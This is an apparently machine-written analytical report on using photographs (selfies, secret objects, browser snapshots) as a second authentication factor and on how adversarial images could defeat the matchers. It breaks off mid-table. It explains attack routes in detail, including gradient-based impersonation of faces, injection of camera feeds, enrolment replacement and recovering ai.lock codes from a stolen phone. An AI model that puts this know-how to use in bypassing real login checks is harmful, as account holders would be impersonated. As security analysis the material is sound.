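# Photographs as a Second Authentication Factor and Their Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples

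## How a photograph serves as a second check

Two-factor authentication requires two different kinds of proof before a service grants access. The first is usually a password. The second factor is often a hardware key or a code sent to a phone, but some services ask for a photograph instead. They may ask for it at login, before a sensitive transaction, or when someone has lost every other proof and needs to recover an account.

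Usually the picture is a selfie, which software compares with a face the user registered earlier. In other designs, the user photographs a personal object or names friends in pictures that the service displays. A user may also have to photograph a screen. For example, someone who sets up a face check with Google on a computer without a camera gets a code on the monitor and continues on another device. Image recognition also runs without prompting the user. A platform can compare a new customer's face with the faces of people it has banned and label the account if it finds a match. The label is a tagging signal if the service then acts on it.

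### Three services that use selfies

Google added selfie video to its sign-in methods on 23 July 2026. The user records a video while looking at the camera and making a few guided head movements, Gronberg and Forszt explained in *Introducing selfie for sign-in* (2026). If the user later has trouble signing in, they record a second video, and Google compares it with the first. According to Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video*, the method is an alternative to a recovery email or phone number. It is currently unavailable for workplace accounts, children's accounts and accounts in the Advanced Protection Program, Google's scheme for people at high risk of attack. Because the selfie replaces a lost proof of identity, it might not count as a second factor in the strict sense. Gronberg and Forszt mention that Google also applies its usual screening for suspicious sign-ins, but they don't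 describe it. How much Google relies on the face alone depends on that screening.

After login, Uber regularly requires its drivers and couriers to take a selfie, which it matches against their verified profile photo, according to *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025). Uber varies the timing so that nobody can predict it, and asks more often when it notices unusual activity, such as several devices on one account. If the photos don't match, Uber temporarily blocks the account and trained staff review the case. The check is meant to catch people who borrow or rent somebody else's account and so already have the password. In Britain, Uber let drivers choose whether software or human reviewers compared their photos.

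Microsoft sells Face Check to other organisations. It compares a live selfie with the photo inside a digital credential on the user's phone, which usually comes from a passport, a driving licence or a staff card. Microsoft says its uses include hiring new staff and "step-up authentication", an additional check before a sensitive action. Microsoft (2024) described a demonstration in which an employee must pass a Face Check before the company's help desk will change a password or order a laptop. Microsoft also uses Face Check in account recovery, for employees who have lost every means of signing in.

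### From picture to decision

All three services must determine whether two pictures show the same person. Researchers call this verification, or one-to-one comparison, as opposed to identification, which searches for one face among many. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the stages of verification in roughly the order used below.

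The camera first captures the scene as pixels, and much can go wrong at this step even without an attacker. When Uber built its check, the dark background of its app left drivers' faces too dim at night. Sachdeva, Kovalev and Bajaj recalled in *Engineering Safety with Uber's Real-Time ID Check* (2017) that the engineers switched to a white screen and raised its brightness so that the phone lit the driver's face.

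Software then detects the face, cuts it out and aligns it so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential face recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of its errors.

A neural network next turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar faces. The test system Mahmoudifar built for a University of Turku master's thesis, *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (2026), turns a crop of 160 by 160 pixels into 512 numbers. The network doesn't need to be trained on the customer's face, because it has already learned from millions of other pictures which differences distinguish people and which come from light, age or expression.

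The system keeps an enrolment image for each user, meaning the reference picture or the data derived from it, and compares the new embedding with the one from enrolment. A common measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products, and divides the total by the product of the arrows' lengths. In a simplified example with two numbers per face, the enrolment embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The owner's new selfie gives (0.8, 0.6), so the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A stranger's selfie gives (1, 0), so the similarity is 0.6. All three arrows have length 1, so the division doesn't change the results.

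Finally, the system applies a match threshold, the score above which it accepts two pictures as the same person. The service then acts on the result, and it can do more than accept or reject the user. In Uber's early version, a driver who was wearing glasses in a picture that failed to match had to take them off and try again.

A separate liveness check usually runs alongside and is meant to establish that a real person is in front of the camera. The head movements that Google asks for are part of this check. An attacker has to get past both tests.

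### The threshold and its two errors

A threshold can fail in two directions. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that it wrongly rejects. Take ten genuine attempts and ten by strangers, with invented scores:

- genuine: 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.55
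- strangers: 0.66, 0.58, 0.49, 0.44, 0.40, 0.35, 0.31, 0.27, 0.20, 0.12

| Match threshold | Strangers accepted | FMR | Genuine users rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

No threshold eliminates both errors, because the highest-scoring stranger scores higher than the two worst genuine attempts. A better model would separate the two groups' scores more. With a given model, the service can only choose which error to make less often, and a bank and a photo-sharing site will probably choose differently. Before launching their check in September 2016, Uber's engineers compared vendors by plotting the share of correct acceptances against the share of false ones over a range of thresholds. They picked Microsoft, which had the best curve.

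Face Check lets customers choose the threshold for a match. In the preview version, developers could set it from 50 to 100, with 70 as the default, according to Microsoft's *Using Face Check with Verified ID*. In a later FAQ, Microsoft put the chance that the person in the selfie is not the rightful owner at one in 10 million for a score of 70 and one in a billion for a score of 90. It warned that a higher threshold rejects more genuine users, for instance when their appearance has changed or the light is poor.

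An FMR is the chance that the system accepts an impostor who tries to get in. The chance that an accepted person is an impostor also depends on how many impostors try. If only impostors ever tried to open a certain account, everyone who got in would be an impostor, however low the FMR. The figure of one in 10 million therefore can't mean quite what Microsoft's wording suggests. A score of 70 also does not mean a 30% chance of the wrong person.

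Very low false match rates are also hard to measure. By a standard statistical rule, if n independent comparisons produce no false matches, the most that can be said with 95% confidence is that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 comparisons without a false match, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion. In the first months of Uber's check, well over 99% of drivers passed. This shows that genuine drivers were seldom turned away, but it does not measure the false match rate, because an impostor whom the system accepted would also count as a pass.

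### Repeated tries, and why a crafted picture is different

Attackers can try more than once. If each try is an independent draw with the same FMR, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − FMR)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − FMR)^n

With a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000, an impostor has about a 0.05% chance of being accepted at least once in five tries. The chance rises to 9.5% with 1,000 tries and passes one half after roughly 6,900. Capping attempts therefore greatly reduces the risk. When a selfie is used to unlock certain features, rather than to sign in, Google allows two completed attempts and then makes the user wait 30 days. If the same cap applied to a one-to-one match with an FMR of one in 10,000, an impostor would get at most 26 tries in a year and have about a 0.26% chance of being accepted.

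Biometric Update reported that the US standards body NIST has lowered the false match rate it requires from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. At the old rate, an impostor with five tries would have about a 0.5% chance of being accepted.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is an idealisation, because the results for five selfies of the same stranger are strongly correlated. A stranger who looks nothing like the owner will fail all five times, while the owner's twin may well pass all five. The formula therefore fits single attempts by five randomly chosen strangers better than five attempts by one stranger.

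The larger problem is that the FMR is an average over random pictures, which nobody designed to pass. An adversarial example is an input crafted to make a model err, usually by running an optimisation against a model. An attacker looks for the highest-scoring picture within reach, and the average doesn't limit how high that picture can score. A system could reject every stranger in a test of 30,000 and still accept an altered picture that no such test would contain. In the example above, the stranger who scored 0.58 failed at a threshold of 0.60. An alteration that raises the score by 0.03 would get that person in, and the FMR doesn't measure how hard such an alteration is to find.

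The usual biometric error rates describe random inputs and leave out the active attacker, so they reveal little about resistance to attack, as the Android Developers Blog (2018) pointed out. Android therefore added one rate for spoofs, such as a replayed recording or a picture of the owner's face, and another for impostors who mimic the owner. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* keeps both separate from the ordinary false acceptance rate. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, makes a similar distinction. The change log in its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) records that in 2017 the drafters replaced "Active Impostor Attempt" with "Zero-Effort Impostor Attempt", a fairly exact description of what a false match test measures. Its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) sets separate criteria for attacks with false objects. But a spoof rate is also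 an average, taken over the photographs and masks that a laboratory tried, so it does not bound the success rate of a crafted input either.

Mahmoudifar tested a system that performed well on ordinary pairs of faces, then slightly altered one picture in each pair to raise the similarity of strangers and lower that of genuine pairs. Accuracy fell substantially, and the attacks on strangers' pairs, which would let an intruder in, succeeded more often than those on genuine pairs. The conditions were nearly ideal for the attacker. Mahmoudifar had full knowledge of a publicly available model and changed the pixels directly, after face detection and alignment, without having to present the altered picture to a camera. The thesis is good evidence that a low error rate on ordinary pictures does not imply safety, but weak evidence about what would happen to Google or Uber.

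### Where an attacker can intervene

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, divide attacks into physical ones, which happen between the person and the camera, and digital ones, which alter the picture after capture. A finer division is more useful for a login check because the defences differ at each point of attack.

The first place to attack is the scene in front of the camera, where an attacker can hold up a print, a screen or a mask. Standards call this a presentation attack, and they call the part of the liveness check that looks for such objects presentation attack detection (PAD). An attacker can also use something crafted for the purpose, such as the stickers, glasses, hats and patterns of light that Wang and colleagues list.

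An attacker could also put a translucent film over the camera lens, which would alter every picture without changing the scene. At an airport gate, this would mean tampering with someone else's equipment, but in a selfie check the attacker normally supplies the phone.

The data feed carries images from the camera to the comparison software. In an injection attack, the attacker sends the software false image data in place of the camera's output, so no physical object is needed. Microsoft restricts Face Check to its own Authenticator app for this reason. NIST's current guidelines include requirements for detecting injection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* (July 2026).

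In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, perhaps because the model leaked, and can calculate which change to a picture will move the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and must either probe the system and watch its responses or build the picture on a different model and hope it also works on the target, an effect called transfer. Companies seldom publish their models, so Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box attacks are available in practice. Services can also limit what an attacker learns by probing. In Microsoft's preview documentation, a failed Face Check returned an error without the score, so neither the user nor the verifying application could see how close the attempt had come. An attacker with access to the training data might also poison it by adding examples that teach the model to make mistakes, though this is much harder than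 getting through a single false login.

The enrolment record deserves more attention than it gets. An attacker who can replace the stored picture with one of their own face will pass every later check with a genuine photo and no special skill. Google blocks the obvious form of this attack by not letting anyone add a selfie video while locked out or in the middle of account recovery. In Britain, Uber checked the profile picture against the driver's licence before relying on it. Poor records also cause errors when there is no attacker. Sachdeva and colleagues found that most of Uber's early mismatches came from unclear profile photos.

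The last part is the fallback route for people who cannot pass the check. Some users will inevitably have lost the phone, broken the camera or grown a beard, and the service needs another way to let them in. Traditionally they go to a help desk, but Microsoft describes help desks as vulnerable to attackers who talk the staff into granting access. In the automated replacement, the employee proves with a live face that an identity document is theirs, and the system then compares the name on the document with the name on the account. By default it compares only first and last names so, on that description, a namesake with a genuine passport would pass both steps. Microsoft warns that matching on the name alone may be too weak for high-risk accounts, and lets organisations add checks against staff records.

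### Which error the attacker wants

An attacker can aim for either of the threshold's two errors. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to accept them as a specific other person, so they raise the similarity to that person's enrolment image. In dodging, sometimes called obfuscation, the attacker only wants the system not to recognise them, so they lower the similarity to their own stored image.

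The main threat to authentication is impersonation, where the system accepts an attacker as someone else. An attacker who only avoids being recognized at a login screen is locked out. The only benefit might be that a failed check leads to a weaker fallback method, but a badly lit selfie can also make the check fail, so the attacker does not need an adversarial example.

When a service checks faces against a watchlist, a banned user has a reason to dodge, or avoid a match. Uber searches new sign-ups for information, documents and photos that connect them to deactivated accounts. Airbnb, in some places and with the user's consent, compares a stored face template with those of other users to detect misuse of identities. If a service compares each newcomer with 10,000 banned faces at an FMR of one in 10,000, an innocent newcomer has a 63% chance of at least one false match. The service must therefore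 set a much stricter threshold. At an FMR of one in 10 million, the chance drops to about 0.1%, but a banned person then needs to change less to avoid a match. Dodging is also generally easier than impersonation, because any wrong answer will do, while an impersonator needs a particular one. A high success rate for dodging in a research paper is therefore weak evidence of the risk to a login.

Evidence from identity proofing, which establishes who a new customer is, also needs care when applied to checking a returning one. Much of the published evidence on selfie fraud comes from proofing, because banks and exchanges open accounts remotely. Both settings use largely the same camera, liveness check and data feed, so an injection method that works against one may well work against the other. The face comparison differs because in proofing the applicant supplies both the selfie and the document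 with the reference photo, and can forge either. A fraudster who only wants an account in any name can also search stolen documents for a face that resembles their own. At login, the service already holds the enrolment image, so the attacker must match one particular person, and in most designs also needs that person's password or phone. The service also knows the account's usual devices and can limit the number of tries.

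Account recovery falls between the two. Microsoft treats it as "re-onboarding". The employee shows a government document to an outside verifier, as a new hire would, and then registers new sign-in methods. Evidence from proofing applies almost entirely to that case. It applies less well to Google's selfie video, where the reference is a recording the owner made while still signed in, and to Uber's spot checks, where whoever holds the phone has usually already got past the password.

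## The case for photographs as a second factor

The case for photographs rests partly on the drawbacks of other second factors. Hardware keys cost money, and people forget to carry them. A code sent to a phone depends on reception, and the user has to type it in. Almost every phone already has a camera, and taking a picture is quick and familiar. *Camera Based Two Factor Authentication Through Mobile and Wearable Devices* (Azimpourkivi, Topkara and Carbunar, 2017) adds that a camera suits smartwatches and smart glasses, on which typing a password is awkward.

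Azimpourkivi, Topkara and Carbunar (2017), in *A Secure Mobile Authentication Alternative to Biometrics*, prefer photographs of objects to photographs of faces. They argue that faces are almost public, since attackers can find them on social networks, and that a person can replace a secret object that becomes known but not a face whose data leaks. A face also links a person's transactions across every service that uses it. Selfies are as convenient as photographs of objects but lack this replaceability, so only the convenience argument supports their use by Google, Uber or Microsoft.

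### Facebook's photos of friends

Facebook's "social authentication", introduced in January 2011, was an early large deployment of photographs as a second factor. It asked some users to name their friends in photographs after they had entered their password. Facebook wanted to stop strangers with stolen passwords, who presumably wouldn't recognise the victim's friends. It already had labelled pictures because users tag one another.

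The test had seven pages. Each page showed three photos of one friend and six names to choose from, and the user had to get at least five pages right within about five minutes. Facebook set the test when someone logged in from a new place or device, provided that the account had enough friends with tagged photos. Someone who guesses at random gets each page right with probability 1/6, so the chance of passing is

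21 × (1/6)^5 × (5/6)^2 + 7 × (1/6)^6 × (5/6) + (1/6)^7 ≈ 0.2%

or about one test in 500.

*All your face are belong to us* (Polakis, Lancini and colleagues, 2012) showed that a stranger could use face recognition software instead of guessing. An attacker can download the friends' tagged photos from public albums, train the software on them and use it to answer the test. The researchers created 11 dummy accounts, befriended real users, and triggered 127 real tests by appearing to log in from different parts of the world. Using public photos and a commercial recognition service that Facebook had recently bought, they solved 28 tests, or 22%. Processing a test took 44 seconds on average.

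In another 71 tests (56%), the software recognised the friend on three or four of the seven pages. If those answers were right, guessing at random on the remaining pages would pass the test about 13% of the time after three pages and 42% of the time after four. The attacker would then pass between 29% and 46% of all tests. However, the friends in this experiment had accepted requests from fake profiles, so they may have been unusually careless about who could see their photos.

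Polakis and colleagues then simulated a more determined attacker, who sends friend requests to see private albums. With only ten training pictures of each friend, a fairly simple program passed on average, and with more than 100 it got all seven pages right. The simulated tests were probably easier than Facebook's because they always showed the friend's face, while 16% of the photos in the real tests contained no face that a person could recognise.

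An attacker may not need face recognition. If a test photo comes from an album the attacker has already downloaded, they only have to find the matching copy and read its tag. Facebook also let some users skip the test by giving their date of birth, which people often put on their profiles. Legitimate users complained about having to identify inanimate objects that somebody had jokingly tagged.

The attackers used recognition software to identify the faces in place of the user. They did not fool Facebook's own software, so the results are not evidence about adversarial examples. Crafted distortions might even have helped Facebook if they had made the attackers' software fail but left the faces recognisable to friends. The scheme failed because it relied on pictures that outsiders could collect.

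### Pixie and the secret object

Pixie, the system in the first of the two 2017 papers, relies on a picture that outsiders shouldn't have. The user chooses a small object, such as a watch, a keychain or part of a shirt, and takes three photos of it to enrol. To log in, the user photographs it again from a similar angle. Pixie was a research prototype that its designers also released as an Android app.

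Pixie's designers count it as two factors in one, because the user must have the object and know which object, which part of it and which angle to use. The claim about possession is weak because, as they concede, an attacker who gets a picture of the object can use that instead, so a successful login doesn't establish that anyone has the object. Pixie works more like a password that the user photographs instead of typing, which makes it doubtful as a second factor alongside an ordinary password. The designers mention that a secret key stored on the phone could provide the missing proof of possession.

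A service could also try to recognise the camera. The pixels in a sensor differ slightly in their response to light, which leaves a faint pattern of noise in every picture. Software can compare that pattern with earlier pictures from the same phone. A match would be some evidence that the user possesses the phone. But anyone with enough of the owner's original pictures can also estimate the pattern, and could add it to a forged image.

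Pixie compares pictures without an embedding. It finds keypoints, which are small distinctive spots such as corners, and describes the surroundings of each in a short code. It pairs every keypoint in the new picture with the most similar one in an enrolment image, then discards pairs that don't fit a single change of viewpoint. The similarity between a new picture C and an enrolment image R is

similarity(C, R) = pairs that remain / keypoints in C

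If the new picture has 80 keypoints and 48 pairs remain, the similarity is 0.6. Some objects vary more between photos than others because they catch the light differently each time, so Pixie also divides this score by the typical similarity among the enrolment images. If that is 0.75, the adjusted score is 0.8. A small neural network makes the final decision from these scores and other measurements, such as the distances and angles between paired keypoints.

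Filters reject pictures on which Pixie would probably fail, including dark or blurred photos and photos of plain objects with fewer than 20 keypoints. They also reject enrolment images that don't resemble one another, usually because the user has photographed different things. On 122,500 trials with 350 objects, the filters lowered the FMR from 0.10% to 0.02% and the FNMR from 9.83% to 4.25%. Some of that improvement comes from leaving out difficult objects, whose owners would have had to choose something else.

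Azimpourkivi and colleagues also asked 42 students to log into their university's website with Pixie, in three sessions over eight days. Without help, 86% set up an object correctly and 78% also logged in with it. By the last session, a login took 8 seconds on average, compared with 12.5 seconds for a text password in the first session. Everyone still remembered their object, though two people had come to the second session without theirs. This is decent evidence that the idea is usable, but only 21 of the 42 students came to the last session, and 90% of the original group studied computing or IT.

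The students' choice of objects is more worrying than their speed. The researchers had demonstrated Pixie with a pack of gum, and 16 of the 44 objects the students registered were gum packs. Nine students used the same pack as the demonstration without trying a different angle. The students knew the study was about usability, so they may have taken less care than they would with a bank account. Even so, an attacker who knows what people tend to pick should do better than one who tries pictures at random, just as with passwords. The designers suggest storing pictures of popular objects and refusing anything that matches them.

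### Guessing, and pictures that match many objects

To test how well Pixie resists guessing, its designers compared the 350 objects with about 40,000 pictures from the web and research collections, in 14.3 million attempts. The false match rate was between 0.042% and 0.087%, depending on the collection. However, 134 of the objects (38%) matched at least one of the 7,853 pictures from Google. The published averages imply that matching one of these 134 objects took a mean of about 2,400 tries. Pixie therefore needs a limit on attempts as much as a face check does. Knowing the type of object gave the attacker no significant advantage.

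Some pictures matched several objects, and Azimpourkivi and colleagues call these master images. They tend to be cluttered scenes of letters, shadows and shapes, which supply many kinds of keypoints. One picture matched 51 objects, about 15% of the total, although the FMR for its collection was only 0.042%. An attacker who knew about that picture would have had roughly a one in seven chance of matching an unknown object on the first try.

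The designers tried to counter master images by checking the geometry of each match. In a genuine match, the paired keypoints should form much the same shape in both pictures, while in a master image they are likely to be scattered differently. The designers measured how far the paired keypoints lay from their common centre and gave these distances to the neural network. In a collection of 24,000 pictures, the number that matched at least five objects fell from 224 to 88, and Pixie rejected no more genuine attempts than before. This is an improvement, but 88 such pictures are still plenty for an attacker.

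### ai.lock and the stored code

ai.lock, the system in the second 2017 paper, replaces the keypoints with an embedding and tries to store it in a form that is useless to a thief. Its basic version has three steps:

- Inception.v3, a publicly available neural network that its developers trained to classify photographs, turns the picture into 2,048 numbers.
- A statistical method called principal component analysis recombines these numbers into components, ranked by how much they vary between pictures. ai.lock keeps those ranked 200 to 400, which worked best in tests. The designers suspect that these capture the finer details that distinguish one object from another.
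- The software draws random planes through the space of embeddings and records, as a 1 or a 0, on which side of each plane the picture falls. With 500 planes, this gives a code of 500 bits, which the designers call an imageprint.

The last step preserves similarity. If the angle between two embeddings is θ degrees, they fall on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − θ/180. In tests, pictures of the same object agreed on about 80% of their bits, equivalent to an angle of about 37 degrees, while pictures of different objects agreed on about half. The basic version uses 500 bits and accepts a picture if about 68% or more of them agree, so up to 159 can differ.

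ai.lock can't store the imageprint the way websites store passwords, as a cryptographic hash, because changing a single bit changes the whole hash. It therefore picks a random secret x and uses an error-correcting code to stretch x into a string as long as the imageprint. It combines the two strings by writing 0 wherever they agree and 1 wherever they differ, and stores the result along with a hash of x. At login, it combines the new imageprint with the stored string in the same way. This gives back the stretched secret, with an error at every bit where the two imageprints differ. If there are few enough errors, the code repairs them and the hash of x matches.

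Suppose, in a toy example with five bits, that the enrolment imageprint is 10110 and x is 1. The code repeats x five times to get 11111, and combining this with the imageprint gives the stored string, 01001. A new photo of the object gives 10100, which combines with the stored string to make 11101. Most of the bits are 1, so the software recovers the right x. A photo of something else gives 01011, which combines with the stored string to make 00010. Most of these bits are 0, so the software recovers the wrong x and the login fails.

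The paper's main result is an equal error rate (EER) of 0.71%. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and the FNMR are equal, though a service would seldom choose that threshold. The detailed results are slightly better, at under 0.67% for the basic version and 0.17% for a version that also uses an earlier layer of the neural network. Pixie's EER was 1.87%. ai.lock was less accurate when the lighting varied, and its most elaborate version then rejected 16.9% of genuine attempts.

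Azimpourkivi and colleagues tested ai.lock against several kinds of guessing. With real photographs they had set aside, the most elaborate version made no false matches in about a million comparisons. But the comparisons all involved the same 220 enrolment images, so they were far from independent. The researchers also trained an image generator on their own photos of objects. The basic version made about 28 false matches in 140 million comparisons with the generated pictures, affecting only 11 of 1,400 enrolment images. Finally, they generated imageprints directly, without pictures, using realistic statistics. None of these matched when the codes were longer than 300 bits, though a few matched shorter codes.

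These figures depend heavily on the attacker's pictures. When the researchers compared two billion pairs of Flickr photos tagged "toy", the basic version's FMR was 0.035%, about 1,750 times the rate for the generated pictures. Many of the false matches they inspected showed two objects of the same kind, such as two helmets. The most elaborate version lowered the rate to between 0.0004% and 0.0007%.

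### What an optimised attack would need

These trials tested only guessing, not adversarial examples. The pictures came from cameras, web searches or a generator that imitated photographs, and the researchers didn't adjust them to raise the matcher's score. ai.lock's threat model allows the attacker to submit any picture and see the resulting imageprint, which would be very useful for an optimised attack. But in the tests, the simulated attacker used this access only to learn what typical imageprints look like.

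Secrecy gives these systems a defence that face checks lack. To impersonate someone with an adversarial example, an attacker needs a target to optimise towards. A photo of the victim from social media is enough for a face check, but an attacker targeting Pixie or ai.lock doesn't know what the object is. An attacker who does have a picture of the object can show that picture to the camera and doesn't need an adversarial example.

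The target might instead come from a stolen phone. If the phone does the matching, Pixie has to store its keypoints there in readable form, as Azimpourkivi and colleagues point out. ai.lock should prevent this, but with its published settings a thief could still recover the imageprint. A code that corrects 159 errors in 500 bits needs valid strings that differ from one another in at least 319 places, since otherwise a corrupted string could have come from more than one of them. By the Plotkin bound from coding theory, at most four strings can be that far apart, so a thief could try all four and use the stored hash to identify the right one. The phone also holds the neural network and the random planes, so the thief could then adjust a picture until its imageprint came close enough. A stricter threshold would prevent this attack, but ai.lock would then reject many more genuine users, because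 genuine pictures agree on only about 80% of their bits.

An attacker without a particular target could also try to construct a better master image. The picture that matched 51 objects in the Pixie test came from an ordinary collection. A picture optimised to match as many objects as possible would presumably do at least as well, but how much better is unknown because the Pixie trials tested only existing photographs.

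### PhotoAuth and the address bar

PhotoAuth uses a photograph to defend against real-time phishing, in which the victim types a password into a fake website that immediately passes it to the real one. When the real site sends a code to the victim's phone, the victim types that into the fake site as well, and the attacker gets in. *Let Your Camera See for You* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proposes sending the phone a unique link instead. The link opens a web page that asks the user to photograph the browser on their computer. The phone sends the photo straight to the real site, which reads the web address in it and refuses the login if the address isn't its own.

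The phone is the real second factor, because only that phone receives the link. The photo shows whether the user is looking at the genuine site. Users don't need to install anything or notice a suspicious address, so they can use PhotoAuth on a public computer. Sun and colleagues do assume that the browser, the phone and the connection between the phone and the site are secure.

The server runs two programs on the photo. One reads all the text in it, and the other, a neural network, looks for the browser's address bar. The server must combine their results because a phisher could write the genuine address in the page's title or text. For each piece of text, it calculates

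cover rate = area of the text box inside the address bar / area of the text box

and treats the text as the address only if the cover rate is above 0.8. In one example, the real address scored 0.99 and a nearby title 0.32. In the tests, this rule never mistook a title or text on the page for the address.

The researchers built a prototype and took 16,454 photos of browsers, using most of the photos to train the network. On 600 test photos, the complete system failed to read the address 6.83% of the time, in which case the user would have to take another picture. Many of these photos showed most of the screen from a distance, so users who moved closer would probably do better. The researchers also swapped some letters for similar digits in the addresses of 50 popular websites and photographed the results from about 20 cm. The software misread only one of 527 characters. A phisher who registers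 a lookalike address can't count on such an error, which would also have to turn the fake address into the real one.

Unlike an attacker facing a secret object, a phisher knows what PhotoAuth checks for. The phisher also controls most of what appears in the browser window and could display a picture of an address bar showing the genuine address. PhotoAuth rejects any photo in which it finds two address bars, but this works only if it finds both. Even without an attack, the network missed about 6% of address bars in the browsers it had trained on and 16% in two unfamiliar ones. If it misses the real bar and finds the fake one, the server will read the address that the phisher chose. A phisher could try to make this more likely by adding a pattern to the page that causes the network to pick out the fake bar. The main accuracy tests used ordinary login pages, so they don't measure how often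 such a pattern would work.

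## The case that crafted images are a practical threat

The kind of pattern that might hide an address bar from PhotoAuth could also make a face matcher accept the wrong person. The evidence for this threat comes mainly from experiments published between 2014 and 2019. Researchers worked out how to compute such patterns, showed that some still worked when photographed, and wore others on their faces. The models they fooled are old now, and later tests help assess whether the results apply to current systems.

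### Steering an embedding

An attacker who has a copy of a face matcher's model can turn any photo of the victim into an embedding, which becomes the target. The attacker then takes a photo of their own face, x, and searches for a slightly altered version, x′, whose embedding f(x′) lies as close as possible to the target t:

minimise ‖f(x′) − t‖², subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| < ε for every pixel i

The limit ε keeps the alteration small. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) credits this approach to Sabour and colleagues.

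To find x′, the attacker calculates the gradient of the distance, a list with one number per pixel. Each number shows whether the distance grows or shrinks as that pixel gets brighter, and how fast. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that shrinks the distance, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Developers use much the same calculation to train a network, except that they adjust the model instead of the picture.

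The altered photo only has to cross the match threshold, not reach the target. In the earlier example with two numbers per face, the stranger's similarity to the owner was 0.6, or an angle of 53.1 degrees. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to 45.6 degrees, so the attacker would need to turn the stranger's embedding by only about 8 degrees.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, tested how well this works when the attacker controls the pixels directly. They took one photo each of 12 celebrities and tried to pass each photo off as every other person in a dataset of 2,622 people. Each target was the average embedding of up to 50 photos of that person, and an attacker could collect such photos from the internet. All of the more than 31,000 attempts succeeded against a matcher with a false match rate of one in 1,000, and most of the altered pictures they displayed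 looked unchanged. About 98% of attempts succeeded against the same network in its original form, where it picks a name from a fixed list instead of comparing embeddings.

Rozsa and colleagues compared embeddings using two distance measures. Cosine distance was more accurate on ordinary photos but slightly easier to fool, so a service that chooses its matcher by accuracy alone could choose the more vulnerable one. The test's threshold allowed a false match rate of one in 1,000, ten times the maximum NIST now permits. The researchers expected the attack to beat stricter thresholds too, perhaps with more visible changes, but didn't test this.

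### Why tiny changes add up

It may seem odd that changes too small to see can move a score so far. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with the simplest possible model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who wants a higher score brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. If each pixel changes by ε, all the small effects point the same way, and

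shift in score = ε × mean absolute weight × number of pixels

Suppose a linear model scores a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and accepts any score above 0. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01 and the attacker changes each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, each change adds only 0.0001 on average. Across all 10,000 pixels, the changes add 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0, so a picture that scored −0.9 now scores 0.1 and passes.

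Random noise of the same size barely moves the score, because about half of the changes raise it and half lower it, which is why a grainy photo rarely fools a matcher. If all the weights are equally large, the typical shift from random noise is 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves.

The attacker can also work backwards from the score. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, turning a score of s into −s takes a change per pixel of

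2|s| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

In the example, the absolute weights add up to 100. A picture that scored −0.4 would need a change of 0.8/100 = 0.008 in each pixel to score +0.4. That is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that developers build neural networks to behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Over a small range, an attacker can therefore treat the gradient like the weights of a linear model. Their attack takes a single step, changing every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. When they applied a large change that left handwritten digits legible, one network misread 89.4% of the altered images. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, as two networks trained this way misread 86% and 90% of the crafted images.

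The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) found no consensus on what causes adversarial examples, so the linear account is not settled. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out that a deep network could in principle resist adversarial examples, since a large enough network can represent almost any function. Ordinary training doesn't require networks to have this resistance.

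### What survives a printer and a camera

All the attacks described so far change the pixels directly, which at a login would require an injection attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested whether altered images still work when they have to pass through a camera. They altered ordinary photographs to fool Inception v3, the network that ai.lock uses. They printed the altered pictures next to the originals and photographed the pages with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight on. Markers in the corners let them crop and straighten each picture automatically before running the network on it.

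The researchers compared three ways of altering a picture:

- a single step that pushes every pixel away from the correct label
- many small steps away from the correct label
- many small steps towards the label that the network considered least likely, such as "airplane" for a dog

They then measured how often the camera undid the attack. Of the pictures that the network had classified correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it, they counted the share that it classified correctly again once they had printed and photographed them. These are the results for randomly chosen pictures:

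| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Single step | Small steps away from the correct label | Small steps towards the least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
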